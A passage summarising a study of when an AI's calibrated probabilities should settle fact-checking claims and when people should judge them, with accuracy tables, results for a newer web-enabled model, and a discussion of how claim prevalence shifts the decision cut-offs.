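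In the first stage, 1,501 people saw these probabilities and judged 30 claims each. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added information beyond the AI's estimate. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had copied it. The researchers calculated that the AI should decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and that people should judge the remaining claims with its probability shown.

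The second stage compared this policy with others, using new participants who each judged 40 claims. The policy in which people judged the uncertain claims without the AI's help used slightly different cut-offs.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
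| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.4 percentage points when they decided every claim. When the AI decided the claims it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them its probability added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because a probability near 50% is little help in deciding whether a claim is true.

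People lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own judgement. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) also reports a similar loss in deception detection, where the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.90 but people using it reached only 0.76.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how people would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with web access. The model alone was 86.4% accurate. Its true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw the model's probabilities and decided every claim, but rise to 86.7% if people decided only the 13.9% of claims on which they are expected to beat the AI.

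These predictions assume that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from. They also assume that about a third of claims are false. If only 1% were false, and the true and false claims were otherwise of the same kinds, a claim that the AI rated 50% likely to be true would be 98% likely to be true. The AI should then label it true without sending it to a person, at least if both kinds of error are equally bad. With the same cut-offs, people should see only the claims that the AI originally rated between about 1% and 4% likely to be true. If nobody adjusted the AI for the new prevalence, it would keep sending people claims that it rated at 50%, and only about one in 53 of those would be false.
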